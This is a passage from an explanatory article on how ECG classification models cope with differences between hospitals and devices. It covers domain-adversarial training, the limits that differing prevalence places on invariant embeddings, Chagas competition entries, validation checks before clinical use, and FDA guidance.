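Fine-tuning needs diagnoses from the new hospital. In return, it can adapt a model to local diagnostic criteria, which methods without labels cannot do. ADAPTOOD, the system by Vavaroutas and colleagues, decides how much of the network to retrain. It first measures how far the new signals lie from the pretraining signals, on a scale *D* where 0 means no difference. The number of trainable layers, out of *L*, is

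trainable layers = *L* × ½ [(1 − *D*) + exp(−α*D*)]

where α is a constant. With ten layers and α = 1, a mild shift of *D* = 0.2 makes eight layers trainable, and a severe one of 0.8 makes only three, starting from the output. This limits overfitting to a small dataset. But it may be a poor choice for a new machine, because the layers that process the raw signal stay frozen.

ADAPTOOD also trains fewer parameters by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 500 × 500 table of weights, a correction of rank 4 has 4,000 adjustable numbers instead of 250,000. Vavaroutas and colleagues report maximum gains of 7% in accuracy and 12.9% in precision over the best alternatives.

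A hospital with few labelled recordings can adjust only the decision threshold. That was enough in the four-cloud example, where both diagnoses had moved together, but it would not help if the new machine had made sick and healthy patients look more alike.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the source of each recording from the embedding, and the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. The standard version, the domain-adversarial neural network, uses a reversed gradient. A gradient indicates how to change the weights to reduce a loss. The source classifier uses its gradient normally, but the software multiplies that gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The encoder's weights θ then change according to

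θ ← θ − η (∂*L*_diagnosis/∂θ − λ ∂*L*_source/∂θ)

where *L*_diagnosis and *L*_source are the losses of the two classifiers, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. With λ = 0, the encoder trains as usual. The method needs the source of every recording but can include recordings without diagnoses.

Bektanov compared the same network with and without adversarial training, holding out each source in turn:

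| Source held out for testing | AUROC without adversarial training | AUROC with it (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC, China | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Georgia, United States | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PTB and PTB-XL, Germany | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo, China | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shandong Provincial Hospital, China | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The gains from adversarial training are no larger than the effect of choosing a different λ. Validation AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97 for every λ from 0.01 to 1, because the validation recordings came from the training sources and gave no information about unseen ones. When Bektanov chose λ by these scores, adversarial training lost its advantage on the Shandong data, with an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.95 against 0.95 without it. Very strong reversal, with λ = 1,000 and all the training data, lowered AUROC on CPSC to 0.60. MixStyle, which blends the feature statistics of different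 recordings during training, never beat the ordinary network on the Shandong data.

### A limit when prevalence differs

Suppose adversarial training succeeds completely, so that the embeddings have the same distribution at hospitals A and B. If the disease is more common at A, every yes-or-no classifier that uses these embeddings must make errors. The proof takes four steps:

1. The classifier sees the same mix of embeddings at both hospitals, so it flags the same share of patients, *r*, at both.
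2. At a hospital with prevalence *p*, the flagged share equals the prevalence minus the missed patients plus the false alarms, all as shares of the hospital's patients: *r* = *p* − missed + false alarms.
3. The error rate is missed + false alarms. It cannot be smaller than the difference between the two, which is |*r* − *p*|.
4. Adding the error rates of both hospitals gives

error_A + error_B ≥ |*r* − *p*_A| + |*r* − *p*_B| ≥ |*p*_A − *p*_B|

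If a diagnosis has a prevalence of 80% at A and 20% at B, a classifier that flags the same share of patients at both will have error rates that sum to at least 60 percentage points. A classifier that flags 80% of patients could be perfect at A, but would be wrong for at least 60% of patients at B. One that flags 50% would be wrong for at least 30% at each.

The argument holds for any type of network, amount of data or training method, but it assumes one classifier with one threshold for both hospitals. Separate thresholds could avoid the errors, but choosing them requires information about each hospital.

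The limit weakens gradually as the embeddings become less invariant. If the two distributions of embeddings differ by a total variation distance *t* (the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of embeddings), the flagged shares can differ by at most *t*, so the errors sum to at least |*p*_A − *p*_B| − *t*. A perfect classifier in the example therefore needs *t* ≥ 0.6, which lets an ideal probe identify the hospital with at least 80% accuracy, the same figure that the diagnosis alone gave earlier. When the diagnosis rates differ between datasets, an embedding that separates the diagnoses well must therefore contain some dataset information.

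Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related result using the Jensen–Shannon distance, *d*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

error_A + error_B ≥ ½ (*d*_labels − *d*_embeddings)²

The formula applies when the labels differ at least as much as the embeddings. With identical embeddings and prevalences of 80% and 20%, it gives a minimum of about 14 percentage points. The simpler argument gives a stronger limit here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) applies the same idea to groups of people with different rates of an outcome.

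Making sources indistinguishable can prevent accurate classification even when prevalence is equal. In Zhao and colleagues' example, half the cases at each source are positive. Inputs at one source lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Inputs at the other lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right for both. Shifting both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the sources indistinguishable, but it places the positives from one source exactly on the negatives from the other. At each point, any classifier is then wrong for exactly one of the two sources, so its error rates at the two sources sum to 100%.

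Zhao and colleagues saw a similar conflict in experiments on images of handwritten and printed digits. Adversarial training quickly raised accuracy on the new dataset, but that accuracy then declined while accuracy on the original dataset kept rising.

### Matching within each diagnosis

The usual reply is to match embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis instead of among all patients. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, state the condition as

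*P*_A(*z* | *y*) = *P*_B(*z* | *y*) for every diagnosis *y*

A classifier then has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. If both are 95%, the error rate is 5% at each hospital whatever the prevalence, and the two error rates add up to 10 percentage points instead of 60. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that this sum is never more than twice the error rate for the worst-classified diagnosis at the original hospital.

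Matching sources within each diagnosis requires diagnoses from every source, made by the same criteria. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a method that trains a separate source classifier for each diagnosis, plus one on data reweighted to remove differences in prevalence. At a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases for the matching takes about 5,000 labelled recordings.

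Two shortcuts reduce this cost. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the source classifier the model's own predicted diagnosis along with the embedding. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the prevalence problem also affects this method, and proposed estimating the new prevalence from predictions. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 22% of patients at B. The estimated prevalence is

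(0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20

Researchers can then weight A's patients to reflect B's estimated prevalence before they match the embeddings. The estimate is right only if the classifier already has the same sensitivity and specificity at B as at A. If a new machine had reduced sensitivity at B to 16%, the classifier would flag only 7.2% of patients there, and the estimated prevalence would be 2.6%. The method would therefore be least reliable where the equipment differs most.

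*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) notes that matching embeddings within each diagnosis makes the combined distribution of embeddings and diagnoses the same across hospitals only if prevalence is also the same. If prevalence differs, the best threshold can differ too. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives two counterexamples in which embeddings match within every class but the classifier fails on a new source. This could happen with ECGs if two training hospitals used the same type of portable machine for their sickest patients, because the embeddings could match within each diagnosis while the classifier relied on the machine.

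### Adversarial entries in the Chagas competition

In the reliably labelled training data for Chagas disease, every SaMi-Trop recording is positive and every PTB-XL recording is negative. If the embeddings of the two datasets had the same distribution, a classifier's error rates on each would therefore sum to at least 100%. Matching the distributions within each diagnosis is impossible because neither diagnosis occurs in both datasets.

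Dong and colleagues, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, trained on exactly these two datasets. They saw that a reversed gradient could suppress signs of the disease, so they split each dataset by whether the ECG looked normal:

| Dataset | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop, infected | 286 | 1,345 |
| PTB-XL, presumed uninfected | 9,514 | 12,285 |

One classifier predicted these four classes, and another predicted the dataset through a reversed gradient whose weight λ rose to 0.5 during training. Because both datasets contain normal and abnormal ECGs, the encoder can learn that distinction without encoding which dataset an ECG came from. But infection still coincides exactly with the dataset, so the four-class loss rewards information that separates the datasets while the reversed gradient penalises it. The relabelling therefore protects general signs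 of heart disease better than signs specific to Chagas disease.

The final probability was 0.2 times the probability of "infected, normal ECG" plus 0.8 times the probability of "infected, abnormal ECG". Even if the model were certain that someone was infected and had a normal ECG, the result would be only 0.2. This was a disadvantage on ELSA-Brasil, where most infected people had no cardiomyopathy.

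The team scored 0.824 in cross-validation but 0.173 on the hidden test data, and ranked 31st of 41. An earlier version of the paper by Dong and colleagues gives a hidden score of 0.270. This score probably came from the validation data, because papers due on 29 August 2025 had to report preliminary scores, and the organisers released the final scores in mid-September.

Wang and colleagues were in a better position because they first trained on CODE-15%, which includes both infected and uninfected people. They added other public datasets as sources, without using the diagnoses in those datasets. Since only about 2% of CODE-15% recordings are positive, invariance between it and a dataset without Chagas disease need not reduce accuracy much. They trained the encoder to make the source classifier's probabilities as equal as possible, instead of reversing the gradient. They then froze the encoder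 and trained the disease classifier on the better-labelled datasets.

Wang and colleagues' entry came seventh overall and first on ELSA-Brasil, but 21st on SaMi-Trop 3. They call adversarial training and feature distillation (keeping new features close to those of the pretrained encoder) crucial. However, every configuration they list used adversarial training, and their final model did not use distillation.

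Haidamous and colleagues came closest to matching within a diagnosis. They trained their source classifier only on negative recordings from CODE-15% and PTB-XL, so it could not use infection to recognise the dataset. But they labelled the 286 infected people with normal ECGs as negative, which taught the model to overlook such patients. In *Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Automated Chagas Disease Detection Using 12-Lead ECG Signals*, Yu used clustering to find hidden groups in the data and applied adversarial training to them. The initial score was 0.181.

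Three entries did not use adversarial training and allow a rough comparison. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) pretrained an encoder to predict blood test results and fine-tuned it on Brazilian ECGs. *A Cascading Multi-Stage Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Chagas Disease from Electrocardiograms* repeatedly removed the most clearly healthy recordings from the training data. *Transfer Learning and Soft Labels Enable Robust ECG-Based Detection of Chagas Disease* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained network.

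| Entry | Adversarial training | Local score | Hidden test score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenhede and Ranjbar | No | Not given | 0.269 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 0.627 | 0.250 | 7 |
| *A Cascading Multi-Stage Deep Learning Approach* | No | Not given | 0.224 | 14 |
| *Transfer Learning and Soft Labels* | No | Not given | 0.192 | 27 |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | 0.824 | 0.173 | 31 |
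| Haidamous and colleagues | Yes | 0.585 | 0.144 | 35 |

The ranking cannot show whether adversarial training helped. The teams also differed in their networks, pretraining, choice of datasets and treatment of doubtful labels, and any of these could outweigh the effect of the reversed gradient. Each team received only one set of test scores. Small differences in score may also be due to chance. ELSA-Brasil has 280 infected people, so a difference of 0.02 there amounts to about six of them.

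A fair test would train the same network with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, each several times from different random starting weights, and score every model on the hidden data. No team that used adversarial training published this comparison. Haidamous and colleagues added adversarial training as a separate step in cross-validation, where it raised the competition score from 0.731 to 0.765 but lowered F1 from 0.471 to 0.285. However, shortcuts still work in cross-validation on the training datasets, so a method that removed them could lower the cross-validation score while improving results on other datasets.

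## Testing a model before clinical use

Cross-validation on the Chagas training data could not show whether adversarial training helped on new data. A hospital considering an ECG model has the same problem, because good results on the developers' recordings are weak evidence that the model will work on the hospital's own. The following checks are listed in rough order of the effort they take, starting with the least. The early ones need few or no diagnoses, so they can reveal a wrong file format or an unsuitable test set before any cardiologist has to label recordings.

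| Check | Data needed | Bad result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the data | Hospitals, machines, years and labelling methods for all pretraining, training and test data | Test patients or datasets also appear in pretraining, or a diagnosis comes from only one source | Discard the affected test results, or find the missing combinations |
| 2. Compare local ECGs with the training data | A few hundred unlabelled ECGs from each | A large difference | Check units, padding, filters and leads, then go to check 3 |
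| 3. Compare within each diagnosis | Diagnoses made by the same criteria | The difference remains | Look for causes in equipment, age and severity, then go to check 4 |
| 4. Test reliance | Sick and healthy patients from each device, or the same patients on two devices | Decisions change with the device | Retrain on balanced data, or reject the model |
| 5. Hold out whole sources | Labelled ECGs from several hospitals | Performance falls or varies widely between hospitals | Expect the same range locally; train on more sources |
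| 6. Validate on local patients | Labelled local ECGs, ideally with at least 100 cases | Low AUROC, wrong probabilities or a weak subgroup | Retrain or reject if AUROC is low; recalibrate if only the probabilities are wrong |
| 7. Run the model silently | Live ECGs and the diagnoses that follow | Results are worse than in check 6 | Compare live files with archived ones |
| 8. Monitor after introduction | Inputs, alerts and a sample of diagnoses | Inputs or results change | Suspend the model if patients are at risk, and repeat from check 2 |

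The developer usually does checks 1, 4 and 5 because it has the training data. A hospital without those data can still complete check 2 if the developer shares a sample of embeddings or runs the comparison on the hospital's recordings.

### Provenance and overlap

The most useful record is a table that counts the recordings for every combination of source, device and diagnosis. If a cell is empty, a classifier could learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. In the Chagas data, for instance, SaMi-Trop has no uninfected patients.

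Filter settings also belong in the record. *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, an opinion piece on the European Society of Cardiology website, criticises a model that sorted ECG printouts into four classes, including current and past heart attacks, with 99.29% accuracy. The 2020 recordings had a low-pass cut-off of 100 Hz and earlier ones 25 Hz, and the printouts also arranged the leads differently. The critics suspect that these differences, rather than signs of disease, helped the model separate current from past heart attacks.

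Overlap between pretraining and test data also inflates results. *OpenECG* (2025) left each public dataset out of pretraining in turn and tested on it. All three pretraining methods performed better when pretraining included the test dataset. The gains were largest for the Chinese CPSC recordings and INCART, a small Russian collection.

Developers do not always list their pretraining data prominently, so users may have to search for it. According to Abreu and colleagues, HuBERT-ECG was pretrained on datasets including CODE-II, MIMIC-IV-ECG and Chapman-Shaoxing, and two encoders from the MERL project were pretrained on about 800,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG. A hospital that compared these encoders on MIMIC-IV-ECG would therefore be testing all of them on a dataset used in their pretraining.

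The same patient can also appear in both the training and test sets. *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram*, a review of models that detect heart attacks, found that 36% of the studies did not report how they split their data. Several models with an accuracy of at least 99% on random splits lost 4 to 8 percentage points on unseen patients or external data, and some fell from about 99% to about 55%.

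Patient identifiers solve this problem. If a dataset lacks them, software can at least search for identical signals. Such a search found 132 recordings with an exact duplicate in the Shandong Provincial Hospital dataset.

### Two-sample tests on unlabelled recordings

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of recordings could have come from the same distribution. The classifier version works as follows:

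1. Take equal numbers of local and training ECGs, one per patient, and put them through the model's own preprocessing.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict whether an ECG is local.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the two sets do not differ, the classifier's accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n* for *n* test recordings. With 200 test recordings, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 51% is consistent with chance. With 20,000, it is 0.35 points, and 51% is highly significant (p ≈ 0.002), although the classifier still does little better than chance. With a large enough sample, almost any two hospitals will differ significantly.

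The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the significance level, but differences of the same size can have different causes. A classifier could reach an accuracy of 51% because all local ECGs differ slightly. It could also reach 51% if 2% of local ECGs came from a faulty machine and were easily recognisable, and it guessed on the rest. Looking at the recordings that the classifier identifies most confidently would distinguish the two cases.

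The kernel version needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical recordings and approaches 0 for very different ones, usually

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

where *x* and *y* are embeddings and σ sets the distance at which recordings count as different. A common choice for σ is the median distance between recordings. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

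MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

*x* and *x*′ are two different local recordings, and *y* and *y*′ are two different training recordings. MMD² is large if recordings resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. For example, if an embedding is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, and σ = 1, then MMD² is 0.18 when the hospitals' averages differ by 1 and 0.002 when they differ by 0.1.

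Software tests whether an MMD² value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the recordings between the two sets and recomputing MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the *p*-value is about 0.01. When patients have several ECGs each, the shuffle needs to keep each patient's recordings together, because repeat recordings resemble each other and shuffling them separately would make ordinary variation look like a difference between hospitals.

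Neither test can detect annotation shift, because no label enters the comparison.

Tests for dataset shift will nearly always detect some between ECG sources. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), Tuija Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of five public sources an ECG came from, using the signal, age and sex. They report an accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Some of this accuracy may come from recording length, which differs between sources, because the team padded short recordings with zeros to about 16 seconds.

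No accepted cut-off exists for dataset-level separability, either for these tests or for the neighbour and cluster scores. One would be hard to define because the scores depend on the number and size of the datasets, the preprocessing, the pooling and, for neighbour agreement, the choice of *k*. A score of 0.3 therefore does not prove that a model is safe, nor is a score of 0.9 enough reason to reject one. The scores are more useful as relative measures. If a model already works at five hospitals, a user can compute the ten pairwise distances between them and check whether the new hospital lies much farther away. An unusually large distance is a reason for further tests. If the distance is ordinary, equipment checks are a lower priority, but the model still needs validation against diagnoses.

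### Repeating the comparison within diagnoses

A new hospital's data may differ from the training data only because its patients have different diseases. Leinonen and colleagues found that a network that received only the diagnoses could identify the source of the data with 62.5% accuracy. After correction for the 42.4% baseline, its score was 0.35, compared with 0.95 for the network that received the signal, age and sex.

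Differences in diagnosis were noticeable but could not explain most of the separation. Adding the diagnoses to the signal raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 97.3%. This small gain is weaker evidence than a comparison within each diagnosis, because the network could already identify many of the diagnoses from the signal.

The comparison within diagnoses needs enough cases, so the hospital can start with common groups, such as normal sinus rhythm. If the difference disappears within every diagnosis, it probably comes from a change in prevalence, and correcting the model's probabilities may be enough. If it remains, the hospital can narrow the comparison to one age group or one type of machine. A difference that appears on only one machine probably comes from a fault or a setting that technicians can change.

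### Reliance on the device

The PhysioTRACE audit tests a model's reliance on the device by reversing the association between device and diagnosis, which requires recordings of both diagnoses from each device. A hospital replacing its machines can run a simpler test by recording each patient on an old and a new machine a few minutes apart. If the classifier's decision changes for none of 300 patients, the true rate of changed decisions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it changes for 30, the rate is about 10%.

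Some decisions would change even between two recordings on the same machine, because electrodes move and heart rhythms vary. The hospital therefore needs a comparison group of patients recorded twice on one machine. The test covers every difference between the devices, but it cannot detect a shortcut based on patient mix or recording year, because the same patients are recorded on both.

Developers can also test the classifier on stored signals altered in software. For example, they can apply a 0.5 Hz real-time filter to recordings made with a 0.05 Hz cutoff and count how many decisions change. If the classifier is sensitive to such changes, developers need to either train it on recordings with both settings or limit its use to a fixed list of permitted settings.

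### Leaving out whole sources

Leinonen and colleagues tested whether ordinary cross-validation on pooled recordings or leave-source-out cross-validation, which holds out each source in turn, better predicts performance at a new hospital.

The study used 103,438 twelve-lead ECGs from five sources: 43,814 from Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo, 23,274 from Shandong, 21,348 from PTB and PTB-XL, 8,892 from Georgia and 6,110 from CPSC. The task was to recognise sinus rhythm and 16 diagnoses, each with at least 50 recordings in at least four sources. The four classifiers were a residual network, a transformer, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Logistic regression and XGBoost used 20 hand-built features from lead II, plus age and sex.

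In one experiment, the researchers trained four classifiers on one source at a time, estimated performance with five-fold cross-validation, and tested on each of the other four sources. They defined the error as the cross-validated AUROC minus the AUROC on the new source, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. Across two kinds of AUROC, five training sources and four classifiers, 39 of the 40 average errors were positive. For macro-AUROC, which weights every diagnosis equally, the residual network's average error ranged from 0.01 after training on Georgia to 0.07 after training on Shandong. The largest error for any classifier was 0.13.

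A small error can mean that the training source prepared the model well for other hospitals, or only that the source is difficult, which lowers the cross-validated score. Models trained elsewhere did best on the Shandong recordings, sometimes better than in their own cross-validation. About 60% of those recordings are normal, and an easy external test set can make a model look more robust than it is.

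The other experiment trained on four sources and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each source had been the test set. The researchers estimated performance with four folds in both methods:

| Classifier | Ordinary cross-validation: mean error / standard deviation / overall error | Leave-source-out: mean error / standard deviation / overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 / 0.113 / 0.159 | −0.006 / 0.137 / 0.137 |
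| Transformer | 0.040 / 0.026 / 0.048 | −0.030 / 0.034 / 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 / 0.041 / 0.062 | 0.001 / 0.045 / 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 / 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.004 / 0.026 / 0.026 |

These are errors in macro-AUROC, and the overall error is √(mean² + standard deviation²). Leave-source-out estimates were nearly unbiased for three classifiers and somewhat too low for the transformer. Some underestimation is expected because each fold trains on three sources and the final model on four. Results were similar for micro-AUROC, which pools all diagnoses into one score. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance by 0.06 to 0.18, while the mean errors of leave-source-out were between −0.02 and 0.01.

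An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate for a particular hospital. The residual network's leave-source-out estimates typically missed the true value by 0.14, so an estimate of 0.90 could mean an AUROC of 0.76 at the next hospital. For the transformer, the overall error hardly improved. The mean errors come from only five test sources, and if the five errors were independent, the standard error of the residual network's mean would be about 0.06. The spread between held-out sources is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

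Three of the five sources are Chinese and supply over 70% of the recordings, so the study provides less evidence about transfer between countries. The Shandong data also lacked sinus rhythm labels for abnormal ECGs, so the researchers inferred them from the other diagnoses with logistic regression. Errors in these labels would look like a loss of performance between sources. Leinonen and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation when several hospitals develop a model for their own use, and leave-source-out cross-validation when the model is for a hospital without training data.

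Newer studies agree on the direction but not on the size of the bias. Gupta, Hilgendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal deep learning for acute myocardial infarction detection from 12-lead electrocardiogram*, trained a network on 145,656 ECGs from emergency departments at three hospitals in western Sweden to detect heart attacks. They reported results for each hospital from pooled five-fold cross-validation and from a model that had trained only on the other two hospitals:

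| Hospital | AUROC, pooled cross-validation | AUROC, hospital left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sahlgrenska | 0.851 | 0.819 |
| Skaraborg | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Norra Älvsborg | 0.853 | 0.849 |

The average drop is only 0.02, perhaps because the hospitals are in one region, used the same recording format and took their diagnoses from the same kind of discharge code. Even this drop may not come from differences between hospitals. The researchers split the data by recording, and the 96,813 patients had an average of about 1.5 recordings each, so pooled cross-validation could test the model on patients whose other recordings were in the training folds. Leaving out Sahlgrenska also removed well over half of the training data. Gupta and colleagues do not compare the two sets of results directly because the designs differ.

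*A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* pooled six datasets to detect atrial fibrillation. Accuracy was 97.5% on recordings held back from those datasets and 95.7% on MIMIC-IV, but sensitivity on MIMIC-IV was only 70.4%, with a specificity of 98.5%. These figures imply that about 10% of the MIMIC-IV recordings showed atrial fibrillation, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been about 90% accurate.

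It also matters how independent the test sites are from the training sites. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) held out three US sites with 4,092 patients, one from each of three health systems. The seven training sites came from the same three systems, so the training and test sites may share equipment and diagnostic practice. The share of patients with a weakly pumping heart was 8.71% in the internal validation set and 8.72% in the external one, so the study barely tested prevalence shift. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* drew on a wider range of sources, including Canadian and British cohorts, PTB-XL, and hospitals that contributed from 10,000 to 218,776 ECGs each.

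### Labelled local patients

Results from many other hospitals show how much a model's performance varies, but a hospital needs its own labelled ECGs to measure how well the model works there. The local sample has to represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model, including those with poor recordings, mild disease or conditions that resemble the target diagnosis. The labels should come from the best available reference, such as an ultrasound scan for a weakly pumping heart.

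The number of sick patients limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. If a model detects 90 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 84% to 96%. With the same sensitivity but only 25 cases, the interval extends about 12 points in each direction. If the disease is rare, a hospital can save work by labelling all known cases and only a random sample of the other patients, but it must then reweight the results before calculating predictive values.

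If the local AUROC is much lower than elsewhere, changing the threshold won't fix the model, and the hospital has to look for a cause or choose another model. But a model with a satisfactory AUROC can still have a useless threshold. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) lists a 2021 test of a network for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The AUROC was 0.82 and the accuracy 97.0%, but the sensitivity was only 26.9%, so the network missed nearly three quarters of the patients it was meant to find.

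Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. To check this, researchers fit

log odds(true risk) = *a* + *b* × log odds(predicted risk)

on local patients. A perfect model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *a* is below 0 and *b* is 1, the model overestimates everyone's risk, as happens when the disease is rarer than in the training data. If *b* is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a prediction of 10% to a true risk of 25%.

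The hospital can also correct each prediction by putting it through the fitted equation. The equation has only two fitted numbers, so this needs far fewer patients than retraining, and as long as *b* is positive it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It cannot fix errors that differ between groups, for example when one type of machine raises the scores and another lowers them. Each type then needs its own correction.

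The threshold should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Gupta and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which gives both kinds of error equal weight. The best value ranged from 0.34 to 0.50 when they left out one hospital at a time, so no single threshold suited all three hospitals. In the pooled data, the chosen threshold gave a sensitivity of 73.6%, so the model missed about one in four heart attacks. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who had no heart attack, was 97.6%. This was high mainly because only 6% to 10% of the patients had a heart attack.

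A hospital that wants to rule out heart attacks would set a minimum sensitivity, such as 99%, and accept the resulting false alarms. It should choose the threshold on one group of local patients and test it on another, because a threshold tends to perform better on the patients used to choose it than on new ones.

Finally, the hospital needs separate results for age groups, sexes, ethnic groups and types of ECG machine. With 100 cases in total, a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients would have about ten cases, too few to detect anything but a complete failure. The hospital should report the result for such a group with its confidence interval, which will be wide.

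### Silent trials and use beside clinicians

In a silent trial, the model analyses live ECGs but doctors do not see its output, so the output cannot affect patients. Archived ECGs may have passed through an export program that rescaled, filtered or compressed them, while live ones come directly from the machine. Archives also tend to lack the faulty recordings that staff repeated because an electrode had come loose. A silent trial includes these and shows how many alerts a day the model would produce.

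The main difficulty is finding out which unflagged patients were sick. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and ultrasound confirms a weakly pumping heart in 40 of them. If nobody scans the other 900, the model seems to have missed no one. If the hospital scans a random 90 of them and finds two more cases, it can estimate that about 20 of the 900 are sick. The estimated sensitivity is then 40/60, or 67%. This estimate is imprecise, because two cases among 90 are consistent with anywhere from a few to about 70 missed patients.

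Some ECG models have been tested prospectively. Chen and colleagues report that AiTiAMI, a network for ruling out heart attacks in emergency departments, had an AUROC of 0.878 in a prospective validation at several centres. When a score below 3.0 counted as low risk, its sensitivity was 99.6% and its negative predictive value was 99.1%.

The two percentages can also be used to estimate how many patients the model could rule out. The model would miss 4 of every 1,000 patients with a heart attack. These missed patients make up 0.9% of the low-risk group, so that group has about 440 people for every 1,000 heart attacks. If 20% of the patients in an emergency department have a heart attack, the model would classify only about 9% of all patients as low risk. At this threshold, the model is safe enough to be useful but saves little further testing. The percentage classified as low risk would differ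 at a hospital with a different threshold or mix of patients.

Better evidence comes from studies that measure what happens to patients. Chen and colleagues describe a system that detects heart attacks with a raised ST segment, for which doctors must reopen an artery quickly. Its sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 89.5%, and triage with the system shortened the time from arrival to treatment. They consider detecting these heart attacks and screening for a weakly pumping heart the most mature uses. Models that predict future atrial fibrillation or detect valve disease are mostly still in validation studies.

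### Monitoring after introduction

A model that passed every check can become unreliable when the hospital buys new machines, updates their software or starts to treat different patients. The easiest signal to monitor is the share of ECGs the model flags. If a hospital records 4,000 ECGs a month and the model normally flags 400, the monthly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 19, so 480 flagged ECGs in one month would need an explanation. The increase could come from a seasonal illness or a faulty cable. Counting the flagged ECGs separately for each machine helps to tell these apart, because an illness should raise the number on all machines.

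A drop in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If 2% of the 4,000 patients have the disease and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the model misses 16 patients a month instead of 8. A monthly audit of 400 random unflagged patients would find about two missed cases instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hospitals therefore need to repeat the two-sample test on the signals as well, ideally for each machine and after every software update. A log of equipment changes helps explain any sudden difference.

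The labels can also stop being independent of the model. Once doctors see its output, they may order more tests for flagged patients and find more disease among them, while looking less carefully at the others. The model then seems to perform better although it has not changed. The random audit protects against this if the people making the reference diagnosis do not know what the model predicted.

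### Regulation and reporting guidelines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks manufacturers to describe the sources, study sites, sample sizes and demographics of their development and validation data. It recommends that they report results with confidence intervals, separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and recording equipment, and for each threshold that users can select. It also asks them to list compatible input devices and acquisition protocols.

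The FDA's draft warns that models can learn shortcuts, such as features specific to a scanner or clinic, and gives the example of a dataset in which all the diseased cases come from one instrument. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, because performance "may change or degrade over time, presenting a risk to patients", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*.

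The recommendations are not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. In its plan for fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version on the B-list, meaning it would publish the document if it had the resources. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

A predetermined change control plan describes the updates a manufacturer intends to make to a device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a manufacturer with such a plan can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version of the FDA guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025. For an ECG model, a plan could cover recalibration or training on data from a new type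 of machine, and specify the tests each update must pass.

The rules are less settled for models that hospitals build for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that the US Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

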